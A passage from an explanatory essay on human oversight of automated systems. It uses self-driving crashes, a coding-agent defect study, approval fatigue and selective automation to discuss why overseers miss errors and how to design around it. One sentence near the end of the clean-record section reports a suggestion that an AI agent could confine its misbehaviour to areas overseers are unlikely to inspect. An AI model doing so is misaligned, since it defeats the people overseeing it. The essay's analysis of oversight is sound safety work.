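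Other studies that vary the machine's quality give little support to the strong claim. Dell'Acqua cites work by Edward Glaeser and colleagues on restaurant inspections, in which an algorithm helped but a more sophisticated one brought no further benefit. Dell'Acqua suggests that inspectors' falling attention may have offset the gain. Aouad and colleagues cite a study of customer service in which only the better algorithm shortened the time taken to handle queries. They also cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, which found that combining people with AI often fails to improve performance, especially in decision-making tasks.

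Huang and colleagues give an example of a person who did have something to add, a clinician from a dataset of chest X-ray readings. They counted a case as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts' diagnosis. The clinician alone got 44.7% of cases right, the AI alone 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI 39.5%. There were only 38 cases, so the clinician got just two fewer right with the AI than alone, which is far too small a difference to show that the AI did harm.

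## What it means for deploying and overseeing AI

The valley can be wide only if people start out as near-perfect overseers, and driving is one of the few tasks where they might. Car companies also had to decide earlier than most AI developers whether to offer a machine that people must watch constantly.

### Cars that need a driver and cars that don't

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, gives a second-by-second account.

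The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. The operator looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time.

The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept switching its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each switch discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered an emergency, then delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. Uber had added this delay to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms, and it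 relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It based that conclusion more on earlier research than on evidence from this crash. The video had been playing for the whole trip, so the operator may simply have been bored.

The evidence that Uber was complacent about its operators is clearer. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid radar interference, which left the operator as the main remaining protection. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

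Google had met the same problem in 2012. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), written when Waymo was still Google's self-driving project, describes a trial in which employees let a Lexus drive itself on the freeway part of their commute. They had promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew that a camera was filming them, but one still turned around at 65 mph to look for a laptop in the back seat. Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but decided to build cars that need no human intervention, partly because it also wanted to serve people who cannot drive. Its account gives anecdotes but no measurements.

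Other companies, including Ford, kept the driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in which Ford Mustangs using the company's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. CNN (2026) reported that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away, and that the driver-monitoring systems missed glances away from the road. NTSB blamed the Philadelphia crash on alcohol and on distraction, probably by a phone, that stemmed from overreliance on the automation. That driver was also going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, and might well have crashed even without the automation.

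Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also requires a driver who watches the road. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether the system fails to detect when poor visibility has degraded it and fails to warn the driver. NHTSA's summary lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further cases from federal records. A report that the system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash. After a Tesla killed a woman in her home in Texas, the driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Investigators found that the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026).

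Driverless cars crash too. The NTSB is investigating a Waymo car that hit a student in Santa Monica, who reported minor injuries. In September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified it (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). None of these crash counts comes with the distance driven, so they cannot show whether supervised or driverless cars are safer. But driverless cars are easier to assess. A Cybercab's passenger cannot grab the wheel, so m is 1 and the uncaught failure rate equals the error rate. For a supervised car, a regulator also has to know how well ordinary drivers pay attention.

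### People overseeing AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing software, and many ask the user to approve certain actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that repeated requests produce "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper without new data. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the experiment mentioned earlier with 36 people and a coding agent, provides better evidence.

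Each participant used the agent for six Python tasks. In two the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a silent defect that they missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed 43 of 71 silent defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

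People who used agents more often were no better at finding the defects, and programming skill mattered more. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In interviews with 12 other regular AI users, some said they had deliberately stopped checking unimportant work, while others noticed their inattention only after something went wrong. One said they examined a system's work at first but became "mindless" once it had proved good.

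These results support the weak claim better than the strong one. People who already miss 61% of silent defects can't become much less vigilant. If a new agent produced 40% fewer such defects, about as many would get through as now, even if users stopped checking, and any larger reduction would make users safer.

A developer's own reviewers may catch more to begin with, so their performance could drop further. A careful team that catches 95% of a model's misbehaviour misses 5%, and that miss rate could rise 20-fold. If the team relaxes because the model misbehaves a fifth as often, more misbehaviour could go uncaught than before. Mitchell and colleagues describe another way developers could be misled, though they don't show that it has happened. Developers often train models on human feedback, and if they count a tired user's approval as a success, training may favour plans that are easy to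 skim rather than plans that are right.

### How much a clean record proves

Relaxing oversight is sometimes justified, and the amount of evidence needed can be calculated. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

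Yudkowsky's driver falls far short of this. At 100 decisions a day, two months without an error is 6,000 correct decisions, so the error rate could still be as high as one in 2,000, or one error every 20 days. Showing that the car is at least 99.99% reliable would take 300 days without an error. People trying out an AI agent face the same difficulty, because an agent that fails in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure.

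The rule also requires trials that represent the conditions of use. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times before the crash. If one trip in 10,000 had involved a pedestrian crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk, those trips would have included only five such crossings. (The true rate is unknown, though operators did report occasionally meeting people who crossed mid-block.) Even if the car had handled all five correctly, its failure rate in that situation could have been as high as 45%, because the other 49,995 trips would have provided almost no evidence about it.

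If a driver corrects the car's mistakes, a long period without crashes puts a bound only on e × m, the rate of uncaught failures. It doesn't justify removing the driver, because e, the rate at which the car makes mistakes, may be much higher. Developers need to count interventions as well as crashes, and to restart much of the count when they change the software. An AI agent's failures may also not be random, as Yudkowsky warned. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent able to predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect could limit its misbehaviour to those areas.

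### Doing without the overseer

Google chose to withhold the product until it needed no overseer. This avoids the valley because no one has to stay vigilant, but it delays the benefits of a supervised car. Google's volunteers found their commutes less stressful and tiring, and such a car could also save lives while engineers work on a driverless one.

Suppose that human drivers kill 100 people a year on a certain set of roads, that supervised cars would kill 80, and that driverless cars are five years away. Waiting for driverless cars would then lead to 100 more deaths. If inattentive drivers pushed the supervised figure up to 110, waiting would prevent 50. So the objection to delay is strong when the supervised system, with drivers as attentive as they really are, is safer than what people use now. It doesn't matter for this decision whether an earlier, less reliable version of the system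 would have been safer still. Supervised cars may also bring driverless ones closer by supplying data, and Tesla plans to make hundreds of thousands of cars already on the road fully automatic, according to Condon.

Selective automation is a less drastic option, in which the AI's answer is final where it is dependable and people decide the remaining cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with an online fact-checking task. An AI based on GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and participants, who earned more for accurate answers, could look things up. The researchers first measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence, then used the results to design several ways of dividing the work.

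| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than having people review every case or automating them all. With the cases divided, showing people the AI's estimate made no significant difference.

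Participants relaxed when the AI's estimates were confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated certainly true than on one it rated fifty-fifty, but this did little harm to their accuracy. The larger problem was that they overruled confident estimates that were right, because they trusted their own information too much. Complacency was therefore not the main reason to remove participants from decisions where the AI's estimate was confident.

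In an August 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of using a better model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access. Alone, the model classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The best division of work between people and the model would still send 13.9% of statements to people but raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Having people decide every case with the model's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's.

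Selective automation depends on the system detecting when it is likely to be wrong. The fact-checking AI's estimates were calibrated, so statements it rated 80% likely were true about 80% of the time. The software in Tempe did not treat the pedestrian as an obstacle until just over a second before impact, so it would not have handed the decision to a person in time. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns the same weakness. Average accuracy is also a poor goal where a single confident error could be catastrophic.

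### Keeping overseers alert

Where human oversight has to remain, an organisation can plant known errors in the system's output and see whether overseers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest a break, a change of task or retraining for overseers who miss them. Planted errors make checking worthwhile more often, and they let the organisation measure the miss rate, which is otherwise very hard to measure when real errors are rare. By the rule of three, an overseer who catches all 30 planted errors probably misses fewer than 10% of errors of that kind.

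The coding experiment suggests that the effect on alertness may fade quickly. Immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects. When a correct task came between the two, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. Showing them their results halfway through may have helped more. Detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, but by then they had also had more practice. Planted errors take up overseers' time, and someone has to make sure they are all removed. On the road they would be dangerous, so drivers would have to practise in a simulator.

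Deliberately using a less reliable AI would also give overseers more errors to find, but these errors would be real. The coding agent's users missed 61% of silent defects, so if the number of defects doubled, fewer would go unnoticed only if users then missed less than about 30% of them. Planted errors offer the same benefit with much less risk. A worse AI makes sense mainly where overseers start out catching nearly every error and planting errors is impractical.

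A more direct safeguard is to monitor the operator's attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed cameras that detected when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds, then alerted the operator and sent a report to a supervisor. It also restored the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. The Ford crashes show that attention monitoring can miss distraction. It also cannot detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

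What to monitor is less clear with AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues found that neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably showed whether someone would catch a defect. People who caught one took longer (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8) and spent more of that time not typing, so a monitor that rewarded visible activity could encourage the wrong behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers could use such data for surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better.

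Someone also has to act on what the monitoring finds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, where others look for patterns over time and change the system or the way people work with it. Before the crash, Uber had the cameras for systemic oversight but hardly used them.

Regular work without the AI is meant to preserve skill. The evidence that AI erodes skill is thin, but the link between programming ability and catching defects suggests that skill is worth protecting. Work is slower without the AI, and the results may be worse. Manual practice would not have helped the operator in Tempe, who was not watching the road.

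### Limiting the harm

The remaining approach is to accept that overseers will miss some errors and reduce the damage each one can do. This lowers h, the average harm of an uncaught error in the earlier notation, and it works even when nobody is watching. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking is an example. When Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the Tempe crash with a dummy and the braking switched on, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber has since left that braking on during tests. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB called for changes to BlueCruise to reduce excessive speeding, which would make a missed hazard less deadly.

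Developers can restrict which files and accounts an AI agent can reach, make most of its actions reversible, and require approval only for the rest. Fewer requests should also reduce approval fatigue. But these limits make the agent less useful and sometimes cause false alarms, which Uber was trying to avoid when it delayed the braking. Developers must also foresee which actions could do serious harm, which is easier for a payment or a deleted database than for a subtle defect in code that other people will use.
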